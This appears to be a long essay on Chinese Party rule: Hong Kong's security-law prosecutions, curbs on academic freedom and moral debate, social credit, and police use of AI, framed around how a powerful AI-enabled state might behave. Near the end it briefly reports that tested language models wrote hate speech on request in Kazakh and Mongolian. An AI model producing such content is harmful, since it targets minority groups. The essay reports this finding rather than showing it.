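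The law created four offences: secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign countries or other outside forces. The maximum penalty is life in prison. Subversion includes seriously interfering with the government's work by any "unlawful means", even without violence. The law also covers what people do abroad, even if they have never lived in Hong Kong, so an American in Ohio who campaigns for sanctions could break it. Residents can be arrested for supporting people overseas. ChinaFile's *Updates to Our Database of Arrests* (2024) records that police arrested four people for paying to subscribe to the online accounts of two exiled politicians.

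The chief executive chooses which judges may hear national security cases, and three of these judges can sit in place of a jury. Judges must refuse bail unless they have good reason to believe that the defendant won't endanger national security again. Mainland security agents also have an office in the city, which local courts have no jurisdiction over.

Beijing then changed how Hong Kong elects its legislature. In July 2020, more than 600,000 people had voted in an unofficial primary, which the opposition held to improve its chances of winning its first majority in the 70-seat legislature, according to the South China Morning Post. The government postponed the election, citing COVID. In March 2021, Beijing imposed rules that expanded the legislature to 90 seats, cut the number that ordinary voters fill directly from 35 to 20, and required a committee to check that every candidate is a patriot.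 Turnout fell from 58 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent in 2021, and was hardly higher in December 2025.

In March 2024 the new legislature passed a security law in 11 days, with no votes against it. The government had dropped a similar bill in 2003. The new law added offences such as treason and external interference, and raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if a foreign force is involved.

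### The prosecutions

By early April 2026, the police had arrested 394 people on national security grounds, prosecutors had charged 208 and courts had convicted 180, according to the Ministry of State Security in China Daily's *Ministry highlights success of national security law in Hong Kong stability* (2026). That is one arrest for every 19,000 residents, a far smaller share than in Xinjiang's Konasheher county, where the authorities locked up more than one adult in eight.

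Hardly anyone who goes to court is acquitted. *Awaiting Justice*, a Reuters investigation by Arranz, Bankova and colleagues, traced 238 arrests and found 127 people sentenced and five acquitted, so about 96 per cent of the finished cases ended in a sentence. The average prison term was more than three and a half years. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so the bail figures are better evidence about the judges than the conviction rate is. Courts refused bail to four-fifths of the defendants who asked for it, and defendants who denied the charges and were convicted waited an average of two and a half years between arrest and sentence. A defendant who was refused bail and faced a short term could therefore spend longer in jail by fighting the charges than by pleading guilty.

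The biggest case concerned the primary, which the law professor Benny Tai helped to plan. Tai wanted an opposition majority to veto the government's budget. Under the Basic Law, the chief executive must resign if the legislature rejects the budget and a newly elected legislature rejects it again. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported that police arrested 55 democrats in January 2021 and prosecutors charged 47 of them. Thirty-one pleaded guilty. The judges ruled that vetoing budgets regardless of their contents, to force the government out, would have been subversion. In 2024 the court acquitted two defendants and sentenced the other 45 to between four and ten years in prison.

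In August 2026, eleven of them won permission to appeal to the city's highest court. The blog post *In the courts* (biglychee, 2026) points out that Beijing can override the court's decision by issuing an interpretation of the security law.

Jimmy Lai, who founded the pro-democracy newspaper Apple Daily, received the longest sentence so far. In December 2025 three judges convicted him of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious articles, and in February 2026 they sentenced him, at age 78, to 20 years. AFP's *Hong Kong sentences pro-democracy mogul Jimmy Lai to 20 years in jail* (2026) reports that the previous longest sentence was Tai's ten years. Lai's sentence is also longer than the 11 years the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo got on the mainland in 2009 for inciting subversion.

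Lai decided not to appeal. In November the government asked the same judges to let it seize more than HK$120 million ($15 million) of his assets, to cut off what it called a source of money for crime (The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026)). His lawyer called this an extra punishment, and the judges put off their ruling by up to six months (The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026)). Donald Trump raised Lai's case with Xi in the autumn, but Lai was still in prison at the start of December.

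Joshua Wong's case suggests that the authorities can hold a prisoner for as long as they like. He was due to leave prison in January 2027 after serving his sentence for his part in the primary. In 2025 prosecutors charged him again, with conspiring to seek foreign sanctions. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2026 a judge sentenced him to ten years (Leung, *Hong Kong activist Joshua Wong sentenced to 10 years in prison*, 2026). Wong, who is 30, has appealed. He wrote that he had believed he was acting within the law and later realised he was wrong (ABC News, *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term*, 2026).

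In September the court also jailed three organisers of the city's annual vigil for the dead of June 1989, for terms ranging from five years and two months to seven years and three months. The security secretary, Chris Tang, said their group had aimed to overthrow the Party's leadership. For three decades, the group had legally called for an end to one-party rule.

Apple Daily closed in June 2021, after police arrested its executives and froze its accounts. That December, 200 officers arrested journalists and board members of Stand News, a leading news website (ChinaFile's *Arrest Data Show National Security Law Has Dealt a Hard Blow* (2022)). The site shut the same day. More than 60 civil society groups have disbanded since 2020. The Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve the day before the court convicted Lai.

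Many people left Hong Kong, including more than 150,000 who have moved to Britain on a visa it created for Hongkongers in 2021. The city's population has recovered, largely because mainlanders have moved in.

### After the opposition had gone

The Party acted in 2020 because it felt threatened, which limits what we can learn from Hong Kong about how a Party with nothing to fear would behave. The years since 2021 are more useful because the marches have stopped and the best-known opposition politicians are in prison, abroad or silent. If the Party repressed people only as far as its safety required, one would expect it to have relaxed by now.

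The authorities have continued to tighten their control over Hong Kong. In March 2026 police gained the power to demand the passwords to suspects' devices, and in June the chief executive gained the power to treat any crime as a national security case, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Restaurant licences now include national security clauses. Police arrested independent booksellers in July and a journalist, Tang Ho-wing, in September (Committee to Protect Journalists' *National Security Law*). The UK government (2026) counted 69 new arrests in 2025, although officials had once said the national security law would affect only a "handful" of criminals.

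Some of the newer targets were hardly opponents of the Party. In November 2025 a fire in a group of apartment blocks at Tai Po killed at least 168 people. Miles Kwan, a student, started a petition asking for officials to be held accountable, and police detained him for alleged sedition. His university later expelled him, formally for breaches of discipline. A complaint about fire safety should be what the Party calls a "contradiction among the people", which officials are supposed to listen to. The government appointed a committee under a judge to investigate the fire, so its objection was to residents organising to find out what had gone wrong, not to the question itself.

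A rich government with excellent surveillance could always find a few exiles who lobby foreign governments and a few residents who sympathise with them. Officials might point to these people and say, perhaps sincerely, that they still face a threat.

### What the city kept

A banker returning to Hong Kong after ten years away might notice little difference at work. Money moves freely in and out, the currency is still tied to the US dollar, and companies raised more from new share listings on the city's exchange in 2025 than on any other. The Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) cites rankings that put the city first in the world for economic freedom and third as a financial centre. Foreign companies still use its courts to settle commercial disputes, though several senior foreign judges have left its highest court.

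Those courts also sometimes rule against the government. Appeal judges overturned a fraud conviction against Lai, and in 2023 the highest court told the government to give same-sex couples some legal recognition, though the patriots-only legislature then rejected the government's bill by 71 votes to 14. Trials remain public, including those for national security. In Macau, a former Portuguese colony that China governs under a similar arrangement, a court tried the politician Au Kam San behind closed doors and jailed him for about 12 years, and his family still don't know exactly what he did (biglychee 2026, *More action against Jimmy Lai*).

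People can worship much as they did before. Churches run schools, preach to children and keep their ties abroad, all of which would cause trouble on the mainland. Churches have become careful about politics, and in 2022 police arrested Cardinal Joseph Zen, the retired Catholic bishop, then 90. Residents can also use Google, WhatsApp and foreign news sites, which the mainland blocks. When a pro-Beijing newspaper attacked Netflix in September 2026 for showing a documentary about Joshua Wong, the film went to the top of the local chart.

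### Order after violence

Beijing says it rescued the city. The violence of 2019 was real, and many residents were tired of it or afraid to go out. Beijing also argues that every country protects its own security and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security law that the Basic Law required. It adds that Britain is in a poor position to object. Britain ruled the city for most of 150 years without letting its people elect any of the legislature, and it left behind the sedition law that prosecutors first used against Lai. Tang says Wong had a fair and open trial and pleaded guilty because the evidence was overwhelming.

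The argument explains why Beijing wanted to act, but not how it used the law. The ordinary courts were already dealing with rioters, and have heard at least 2,370 cases connected with the protests, mostly under older laws. The security law was mainly used against other people. Amnesty International's *Hong Kong* (2025) judged that at least 66 of the 78 concluded cases under it involved legitimate expression. Amnesty defines legitimate expression more broadly than a Hong Kong judge would, but the case against the 47 democrats was about a vote they had held, not violence.

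### What wealth changed

Hong Kong's wealth did not satisfy its people or make the Party relax about politics. Chinese officials and state media blamed the 2019 protests partly on housing prices, but researchers who surveyed the marchers found that they cared far more about the extradition bill and the police. This fits what Xi had said privately about Xinjiang, that development doesn't bring lasting security by itself. Hong Kong is an imperfect model of abundance, though, because a typical flat in 2019 cost about twenty times a typical household's yearly income, and some families lived in a single room.

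Hong Kong's wealth may have made the Party's methods milder there. The city has no camps, and its prisoners have lawyers and visitors. The Party had reason to be careful while foreign banks and journalists were watching. It may also have needed less force, because people with careers and mortgages have a lot to lose, and those who couldn't bear its rule could leave. A few hundred arrests were enough to silence a city where hundreds of thousands of people had protested. If a government silenced people everywhere with so few prisoners, statistics on imprisonment would understate its repression.

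The Party's dependence on Hong Kong seems to have mattered more than wealth in determining how much freedom it allowed the city. In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent as large as the mainland's, and the mainland relied on it for capital and trade. By 2020 the figure was between 2 and 3 per cent. The Party accepted defeat over a national security law in 2003 but imposed one in 2020. Xi's character could explain the change equally well, since Hu Jintao led the Party in 2003. But what survived also fits the dependence explanation, because Chinese companies still raise foreign money through the city's markets and investors want courts they can trust. A China that AI had made enormously rich would not need the foreign money or the courts. The survival of worship and private life is more encouraging, because the Party has mostly left them alone even though it gains little from them.

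### What the promises were worth

The promises protected people for about two decades. Between 1997 and 2020, Hongkongers read banned books, publicly mourned those killed in 1989, and forced their government to back down in 2003, 2012 and 2019. Most of the economic promises still hold, but the political ones lasted less than half of the promised fifty years.

The Party does not admit to breaking any of its promises on Hong Kong. It says that "one country, two systems", its name for the arrangement, is working better than ever. In 2017, however, China's foreign ministry called the Joint Declaration a historical document with no practical significance. Since Beijing decides what the Basic Law means, it can always find that it has complied. Britain has declared China in continuing breach of the treaty, and the United States has imposed sanctions on officials, but neither action restored anything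 the people of Hong Kong had lost.

Beijing devised the same formula with Taiwan in mind, and polls there find that a large majority reject it. A much stronger China might one day offer similar assurances to other populations. Hong Kong's experience suggests that the Party would keep those that are useful to it and reinterpret any that let people organise against it. While China is only the largest of several powers, it loses some trade and goodwill when it breaks its word, and the people it disappoints may be able to move to another country, as many Hongkongers moved to Britain. They would not have that option if the Party ruled everywhere.

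## Universities and the freedom to rethink morality

Mainland scholars never had Hong Kong's freedom of speech, but in the 1990s and 2000s they could argue about much more than they can now. They still have some freedom to debate how people should live, which matters for the forecast that the world would be comfortable but stop improving. They can propose ideas as unusual as government by Confucian scholars, but the Party tends to stop them when they criticise its conduct or when somebody starts to organise.

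### Seven forbidden ideas

In April 2013, five months after Xi became general secretary, the Party's General Office sent officials a secret notice, now known as Document No. 9, about seven "false ideological trends". These were Western constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, neoliberal economics, Western ideas of journalism, "historical nihilism" (attacks on the Party's record), and doubts about whether China's reforms were socialist. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is an English translation of the text, which a Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained.

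The ban on universal values matters most for moral debate, because anyone who thinks human rights belong to everybody can judge the Party by a standard it didn't write. The ban on historical nihilism makes it harder to learn from mistakes. The Party had admitted some terrible mistakes in 1981, but it now objected to people who called its history a continuous series of them. The last item covers both people who think market reform has gone too far and people who want more political reform, so the Party wasn't simply siding with the left against the right.

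The General Office told officials to give incorrect views "absolutely no opportunity or outlets", and named university classrooms and private study groups among the places where such views spread. Some people in the establishment objected. Boehler's *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire* reports that Yang Tianshi, a senior scholar and government adviser, wrote that the drafters had wrongly attributed legitimate calls for reform to hostile forces. In 2014 the journalist Gao Yu, then 70, confessed on television to leaking a secret document, which the Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* identifies as Document No. 9. A court sentenced her to seven years in prison, and a higher court reduced this to five.

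Limits on books and archives followed. In 2015 the education minister, Yuan Guiren, said textbooks promoting Western values must never enter Chinese classrooms, and since 2020 schools have not been allowed to use foreign textbooks during the nine years of compulsory education. The foreign ministry opened its early records to historians in 2004 but withdrew most of them around 2013. The state also spent nearly 2 billion yuan ($280 million) on an official history of the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912. Officials reportedly suspended it in 2023 because it relied too heavily on historians who stress that the Qing were Manchus, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *What Will Newly Increased Party Control Mean for China's Universities?*.

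### Who runs a university

Every state university has two heads, a president and a Party secretary. *Solving Agency Problems in Chinese Universities* (Kaiser, 2026) explains that the Party introduced this system after it crushed the protests of 1989. The Party committee, led by the secretary, makes the main decisions on appointments, teaching and research, and the president carries them out. The president is often also the deputy Party secretary. At 31 universities, including Tsinghua and Fudan, the Central Committee makes the final decision on both appointments.

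Since 2017 universities have also needed a Party department to oversee teachers. Professional ethics, which include supporting the Party's leadership, now come first in a lecturer's annual assessment, and a bad mark can block promotion. Times Higher Education's *Party strengthens control of Chinese university administration* (2024) reports that some universities have merged the offices of the president and the Party secretary, and that Tsinghua announced such a merger in December 2023. One of ChinaFile's contributors thought this was largely symbolic, because the secretary had always had the last word. Presidents seem to agree that they have little freedom to act. EducationWorld reports that fifteen of them told researchers that reforms meant to give universities more autonomy had changed very little, and one said "we don't want to stir things up".

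Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) describes cameras in some classrooms, large-scale recruitment of student informants, and compulsory study of Xi Jinping Thought at every level of education. A lecturer who wants to praise independent courts can't know which student will report the remark. The legal scholar Tong Zhiwei thinks professors and editors often censor themselves more than the rules require. Some students still resist. When Fudan deleted "freedom of thought" from its charter in 2019, students gathered to sing the school song, which contains the same words. They had advertised the event as a marriage proposal, according to NPR.

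The Academic Freedom Index (2026) ranks China tenth from last among 179 countries, between Saudi Arabia and Egypt. It is based on 2,357 experts' ratings of how freely academics can research, teach, exchange findings and speak in public, how far universities govern themselves, and whether campuses are free of surveillance and intimidation. A statistical model combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. China scores below 0.2, while Czechia, in first place, scores 0.98. The margins of error overlap, so China's exact rank near the bottom means little. The index also defines academic freedom as freedom from "prescribed doctrine" (reprinted in Our World in Data's *Academic freedom index*, 2026), so any country with an official doctrine will do badly. The United States is now in the lower half too, after its score for university self-government halved in ten years.

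China publishes more scientific papers than any other country despite these restrictions, and Decoding China's *Academic Freedom* notes that researchers in fields such as stem cells often face fewer limits there than elsewhere. Evidently, the Party can get excellent scientific work from people who are not allowed to discuss topics such as the separation of powers. Kaiser writes that the Party made concessions to academics in the reform era partly because so many were leaving for good. If AI did the research, the Party would lose that reason to make concessions.

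### Three professors

Xu Zhangrun taught law at Tsinghua. In an essay published in July 2018, he attacked the removal of presidential term limits and asked the Party to reverse its verdict on the 1989 protests. The university suspended him the next year. After he blamed Xi's style of rule for the mishandling of COVID, police took him from his home in July 2020, accused him of visiting prostitutes and held him for six days. Tsinghua then dismissed him.

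Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist at Minzu University in Beijing, ran a website where Uyghurs and Han could discuss their grievances. He opposed independence and asked the government to honour its own law on regional autonomy. In September 2014, after prosecutors used his lectures as evidence, a court sentenced him to life in prison for separatism.

Cai Xia spent her career teaching officials at the Central Party School. In 2020 someone leaked a recording in which she compared Xi to a mafia boss and called the Party a political zombie. The Party expelled her and stopped her pension, although she had retired eight years earlier and was in the United States.

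Most Chinese professors never get into trouble like this. But a professor who loses a post for political reasons can't easily find another, because every state university answers to the same Party. Ilham's sentence is the most discouraging of the three, because he had offered lawful, practical criticism of the kind officials say they welcome.

### What people can still argue about

The Confucian thinker Jiang Qing rejects Marxism and Western democracy as a basis for government. He wants a parliament with three chambers: one of Confucian scholars, one that represents the people, and a third, led by a descendant of Confucius, that represents China's history and religions. Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan, argues in *Against Political Equality* (2019) for balancing an elected house with one whose members are chosen for ability and virtue, while protecting free speech and the rule of law.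 Either plan would end the Party's monopoly on power. The Party has let both men work in China, probably because few people read them and nobody is organising to carry out their plans.

The New Left, a loose group of scholars that includes Wang Hui at Tsinghua, has criticised market reforms since the 1990s for harming workers and farmers. Xi's common prosperity programme addresses some of the same concerns, so argument can still influence policy. But in 2012, during a struggle among the leaders, the authorities shut down Utopia, a popular left-wing website.

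Animal welfare has also made some progress. China has no general law against cruelty to animals, but volunteers have stopped lorries on motorways to rescue dogs from slaughter, and in 2020 Shenzhen became the first mainland city to ban eating dogs and cats. AI ethics is another fairly safe subject. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped draft the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which call for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy.

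Campaigners have fared much worse than theorists. In March 2015 police detained five feminists for 37 days because they had planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. That December China passed its first law against domestic violence, which feminists had long wanted. In 2024 a court sentenced Huang Xueqin, a journalist who had helped women report harassment, to five years in prison for inciting subversion.

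Some labour activists took the official doctrine seriously. In 2018, students from university Marxist societies went to support workers who were trying to form a union at Jasic, a Shenzhen manufacturer. Police detained about 50 people in one raid. Freedom House counted nearly 2,500 labour protests in 2025, but workers are still not allowed to form independent unions.

China legalised homosexuality in 1997 and stopped classing it as a mental illness in 2001. Gay people can live far more openly than in 1990. But Shanghai's Pride festival ended in 2020, the messaging service WeChat closed dozens of LGBT student groups' accounts in 2021, and the Beijing LGBT Center shut in 2023. The Party can evidently accept, or at least tolerate, a moral reform while preventing the people who want it from organising.

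### The argument for open criticism

The case for moral reflection starts from the premise that some of our present values are wrong and we don't know which. Most people believe this was true of their great-grandparents. If moral errors usually come to light because somebody criticises them, a society that punishes critics will keep more of its errors, and lock-in would make the remaining ones permanent.

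John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that anyone who silences an opinion is claiming to be infallible. The opinion may be true, in which case people lose the chance to correct a mistake. It may be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the truth.

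How much censorship costs in the long run depends mainly on lock-in. Suppose two societies each start with ten serious moral errors. Every year the open society has a 1 per cent chance of correcting each error, and the closed one a 0.1 per cent chance. After a century the open society has about four errors left and the closed one about nine. After a thousand years the closed society is also down to about four, and after five thousand it has almost none. That is a terrible delay for everyone who lives through it, but a short one for a civilisation that might last millions of years. The loss becomes enormous only if the chance of correction falls to zero. (The sum flatters open societies, because it ignores the new errors they adopt.)

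China has sometimes corrected abuses after public criticism. In 2003 Sun Zhigang, a young migrant in Guangzhou, died after a beating in a centre where police held people without the right papers. Newspapers reported his death, three legal scholars petitioned the legislature, and within about three months the government abolished this detention system. One of the scholars, Xu Zhiyong, is now serving 14 years for subversion.

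### Whether moral progress is Western

Mill himself used China as a warning. He thought it had stood still for thousands of years because its people had all learned to think alike. He was wrong about Chinese history, and he also thought that peoples he considered backward were not ready for liberty. (He worked for the East India Company for 35 years.)

The end of foot-binding is a good counterexample to the claim that moral progress comes from the West. In Ding county, south of Beijing, 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, and none of those born after 1919 did. Foreign missionaries campaigned against the practice, and Chinese reformers such as Kang Youwei founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The reform, which succeeded within a generation, relied on independent associations and foreign criticism.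 The Party now treats both as threats.

Open societies also commit atrocities. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about AI and extreme beliefs, an Indonesian scholar pointed to Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people and which the United States encouraged. A reply defending the essay said that such crimes violate liberal principles and that the United States government eventually declassified the documents. Others objected that communists make the same excuse. That objection is fair, but the declassified files still matter. Although they came far too late for the victims, Americans can use them to argue that their government did wrong, while Chinese historians have been losing access to their own country's files.

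### Leaving it to able officials

Moral progress may depend more on wise leaders than on outspoken critics. Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist, argues in *The China Model* (2015) that a large country can do well by choosing its top leaders for ability and virtue instead of by election. Voters often neglect people who can't vote, such as foreigners and future generations, and well-chosen officials might do better.

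Bell was a dean at Shandong University from 2017 to 2022. In ChinaFile's discussion, he recalls that eight people, three of them Party secretaries, made the major decisions together, while a committee of 14 professors decided on hiring. The secretaries spent much of their time helping students with jobs and personal troubles. But Bell says that censorship has worsened and that he hasn't met a single academic who likes the trend. In *Governance in Chinese Universities*, Wen and Marginson also call for more room for diverse ideas.

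So even a defender of government by able officials wants scholars to be freer. The one-child policy shows why, since highly educated officials kept it for years after demographers appealed for change. Officials who choose their own successors are also likely to choose people who share their blind spots.

### Asking a machine what is right

Public debate could still be necessary even if a superintelligence could review in an afternoon every argument Mill wanted people to hear, because somebody would have to decide what the superintelligence was for. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers three possibilities, and each would work differently under the Party.

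The AI might simply do what its owners ask. It would then examine the Party's morals only if the leaders told it to.

The AI might instead do what China's leaders would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. According to the essay, this probably would not reform a fanatic, whose deepest wish may be to have his existing beliefs confirmed. Chinese leaders have been more flexible than that. Deng abandoned most of Mao's economics, but he never gave up the Party's monopoly on power. An AI that served the considered wishes of someone like him might greatly improve pensions and still leave Ilham Tohti in prison.

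Or the AI might follow a written doctrine. Chinese rules already require chatbots to uphold the twelve core socialist values, which include freedom, democracy and equality. A model that took those words literally might conclude that the Party should release Ilham. In Document No. 9, the Party accused people of distorting its commitment to democracy and freedom, so it would probably treat the model's conclusion as a fault and retrain it. After enough retraining, the model would reliably agree with the Party, and the leaders could then cite its agreement as if it were independent evidence that they were right.

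American companies also train models on principles they wrote themselves, but for now people can compare rival models and publish criticism of them. Mathematicians can use a proof checker to confirm a machine's proof even if nobody fully understands it. No such checker exists for moral claims, so people would have to judge the machine's reasoning themselves, and they could do that properly only if they were free to reject it.

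### What people in China believe

Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu analysed a large online survey in *China's Ideological Spectrum* (2018). People who favoured democratic institutions tended to be more supportive of markets, less nationalistic and less attached to traditional social values than people who preferred authoritarian rule. They also tended to be richer and better educated, and to live in more developed provinces. Because people chose whether to take the survey, it can't show how many Chinese people hold each view, but it is better evidence of which views go together. Like the international data that Christian Welzel analysed, it suggests that abundance might make the Chinese public more liberal, whatever its effect on the Party.

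The survey on eternal punishment mentioned earlier is less reassuring about people in general. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 whose answers passed quality checks. Participants were asked, for example, whether we should create hell if it did not exist. Consistent supporters were those who agreed, said that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. Their share was between 11 and 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

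Critics noticed that in nearly the full sample, a quarter of Chinese respondents said at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal pain. Among those who passed the checks the figure was 10 per cent, so many of the others had probably clicked carelessly, and some careless people may have passed too. The researchers reply, correctly, that random clicking would rarely produce a consistent supporter. A random clicker would have about a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing and a 1 in 11 chance of picking "forever", or roughly a 4 per cent chance of doing both. But "forever" was the last option on its list, so someone who always chose the far end of the scale would easily have passed as a consistent supporter. With about 180 usable answers per country, much of the gap between China and the United States could also be due to chance.

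Even if the gap is real, public opinion has little direct effect on what the Party allows. Taiwan shows how much institutions can matter. In 2017 its constitutional court ruled that same-sex couples must be able to marry. In a 2018 referendum, more than 70 per cent of voters wanted the civil code to keep marriage between a man and a woman, but in 2019 the legislature gave same-sex couples the right to marry through a separate law. Support for same-sex marriage in government polls has since risen from under 40 per cent to over 60. On the mainland, a court in Changsha rejected a gay couple's claim to that right in 2016 after a hearing of a few hours, and most of the groups that might have changed people's minds since then have had to close.

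## Social credit, AI policing and censored chatbots

China's social credit system consists mostly of blacklists and company records. It does not give each citizen a score for good behaviour, though many people abroad believe it does. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), for example, describes the system as gathering large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring". Police AI and censored chatbots get less attention abroad, but they are better evidence of how the Party would use powerful AI.

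### Blacklists and company records

In June 2014 the State Council published a plan to build a social credit system by 2020. Fraud, unsafe food and unpaid debts were serious problems, and the planners wanted to penalize those who broke rules and promises. The plan covered officials, companies, courts and individuals, but left most of the details to ministries and cities. They worked separately and produced dozens of schemes that didn't fit together.

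The courts run the scheme that hurts individuals most. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names of people who can obey a judgment, usually by paying a debt, but don't. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. By mid-2019 the ban had stopped about 27 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 6 million to buy high-speed rail tickets. In late 2023 the list had about 8.5 million people on it, roughly one adult in 130. Most can get off the list by paying what they owe.

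A critic can still end up on a list of debtors. In 2017 the investigative journalist Liu Hu found that he couldn't buy a plane ticket. He had lost a defamation case over his reporting, and the court had put him on the list because it considered his apology insincere.

The Berlin think tank MERICS found in 2021 that most of the social credit system deals with companies. Every firm has an 18-digit code, which regulators use to track its record on tax, food safety and pollution. Tax officials grade firms from A to D and inspect those with a D more closely. Much of this is ordinary regulation.

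The idea of a citizen score comes partly from Sesame Credit, a private rating that Jack Ma's finance company offered its customers, and partly from local experiments. Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong, gave each of its 740,000 adults 1,000 points. They lost five points for a traffic ticket and could earn 30 for a heroic act. People with more than 1,050 points got about $50 off their winter heating and could borrow public bicycles without a deposit. One neighbourhood added a penalty for illegally spreading religion. In December 2020 the central government told local officials to stop imposing penalties that had no basis in law, and Rongcheng then made its scheme voluntary.

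In March 2025 the Party and the State Council issued 23 guidelines for unifying China's local social credit systems. The guidelines require officials to collect data and impose penalties only according to published national lists, and to give people a way to repair their records. They don't create a national score. The leaders have had more than ten years to introduce one, so they probably don't want to grade everybody's daily conduct. But officials in parts of Xinjiang have scored people. On forms reported from Ürümqi in 2017, residents started with 100 points and lost 10 for each of several factors, such as being Uyghur, praying daily or having relatives abroad. Those with low totals were labelled unsafe and risked being sent to internment camps.

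### What surveys can show

Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users about social credit in 2018. Four-fifths approved of it and 1 per cent disapproved. Richer, older and better-educated people were more likely to approve. But most respondents used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, and only about 7 per cent said they belonged to a government one, so many probably had in mind something more like a loyalty card than a blacklist when they answered.

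Censorship also affects what people know when they answer surveys. Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao later told some Chinese students that the government could use social credit for repression, and their support for the system fell. Telling others that it helped keep order did not change their support, perhaps because state media had already told them this.

People may also be afraid to answer honestly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tested for this with a method that hides individual answers. In a simple version, researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements, and the other half the same three plus one supporting the Party. They ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, about 60 per cent of people support the Party. More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Party when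 asked directly, but estimated support was between 50 and 70 per cent with this method. If people exaggerated their approval of social credit as much, roughly half might still favour it.

### Facial recognition and protest

The best statistical evidence on police AI comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They asked whether unrest led Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduced unrest. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and compared these, by place and quarter, with about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

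The police bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a county and a province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, the police signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. The economists therefore used an algorithm to find weather conditions, such as combinations of thunder and visibility, that were associated with local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether this weather had less effect on unrest where the police already had more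 AI.

Police AI weakened the effect of protest-prone weather on unrest. With an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-prone weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the effect was 0.69, a quarter smaller. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced the effect by half or more. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as public banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that police use mattered, not just local wealth or interest in technology.

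The estimated reduction is a quarter, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The police also didn't deploy the technology at random, so places that bought a lot of it may have become better at preventing protest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues do not think that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Two of their other results may matter more in the long run. After buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, which is early evidence that machines can replace some human enforcers. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for commercial customers. Government spending on repression therefore helped to pay for innovation in this industry, although economists have often argued that dictatorship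 stifles it.

### Language models in police work

Chinese officials hope that newer AI will help decide what to do about the people facial recognition identifies. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, collects examples from tenders and police announcements. Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai, ordered a system from Baidu to detect illegal parking and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. A county police bureau in Gansu said that its platform, which includes DeepSeek, could analyse suspects' movements.

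China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes models that combine camera footage with social media posts and reports from social services to predict trouble. Zhang's *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web with the help of AI* (2026) reports that police-linked researchers have also built tools to sort illegal and sensitive material on the dark web.

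Some claims about AI policing in China are sales talk. At a police equipment fair in Beijing, companies showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation" (Zhang 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). Ryan and colleagues warn that both vendors and officials gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. But even an exaggerated tender is fair evidence of what officials want.

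Prosecutors in Shanghai have a system that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, or ask for probation when it recommends prison, must explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. This may catch some corrupt favours, but it also makes it harder to be lenient. Wang Yongzhi, who quietly released 7,000 people from the camps in Yarkand, could hardly have done so if he had needed to file a form for each one.

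These systems are fragmented. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, argues that Xi has centralised authority over the security services without unifying the bureaucracy beneath him, and that AI is a workaround for this. It may also create new weaknesses, because a leader who relies on a model depends on whatever local police put into it, much as Mao depended on harvest reports. But fragmentation gives citizens little protection. After comparing six systems, including American, British and Dutch ones, Sania and colleagues concluded that fragmented systems can also serve repression, because nobody is clearly responsible for them.

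Speakers of small languages have some protection for now. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) report in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that the models they tested would still write hate speech on request in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. Companies earn little from making their models better at Uyghur or Tibetan, so the state is paying for models that can monitor those languages.

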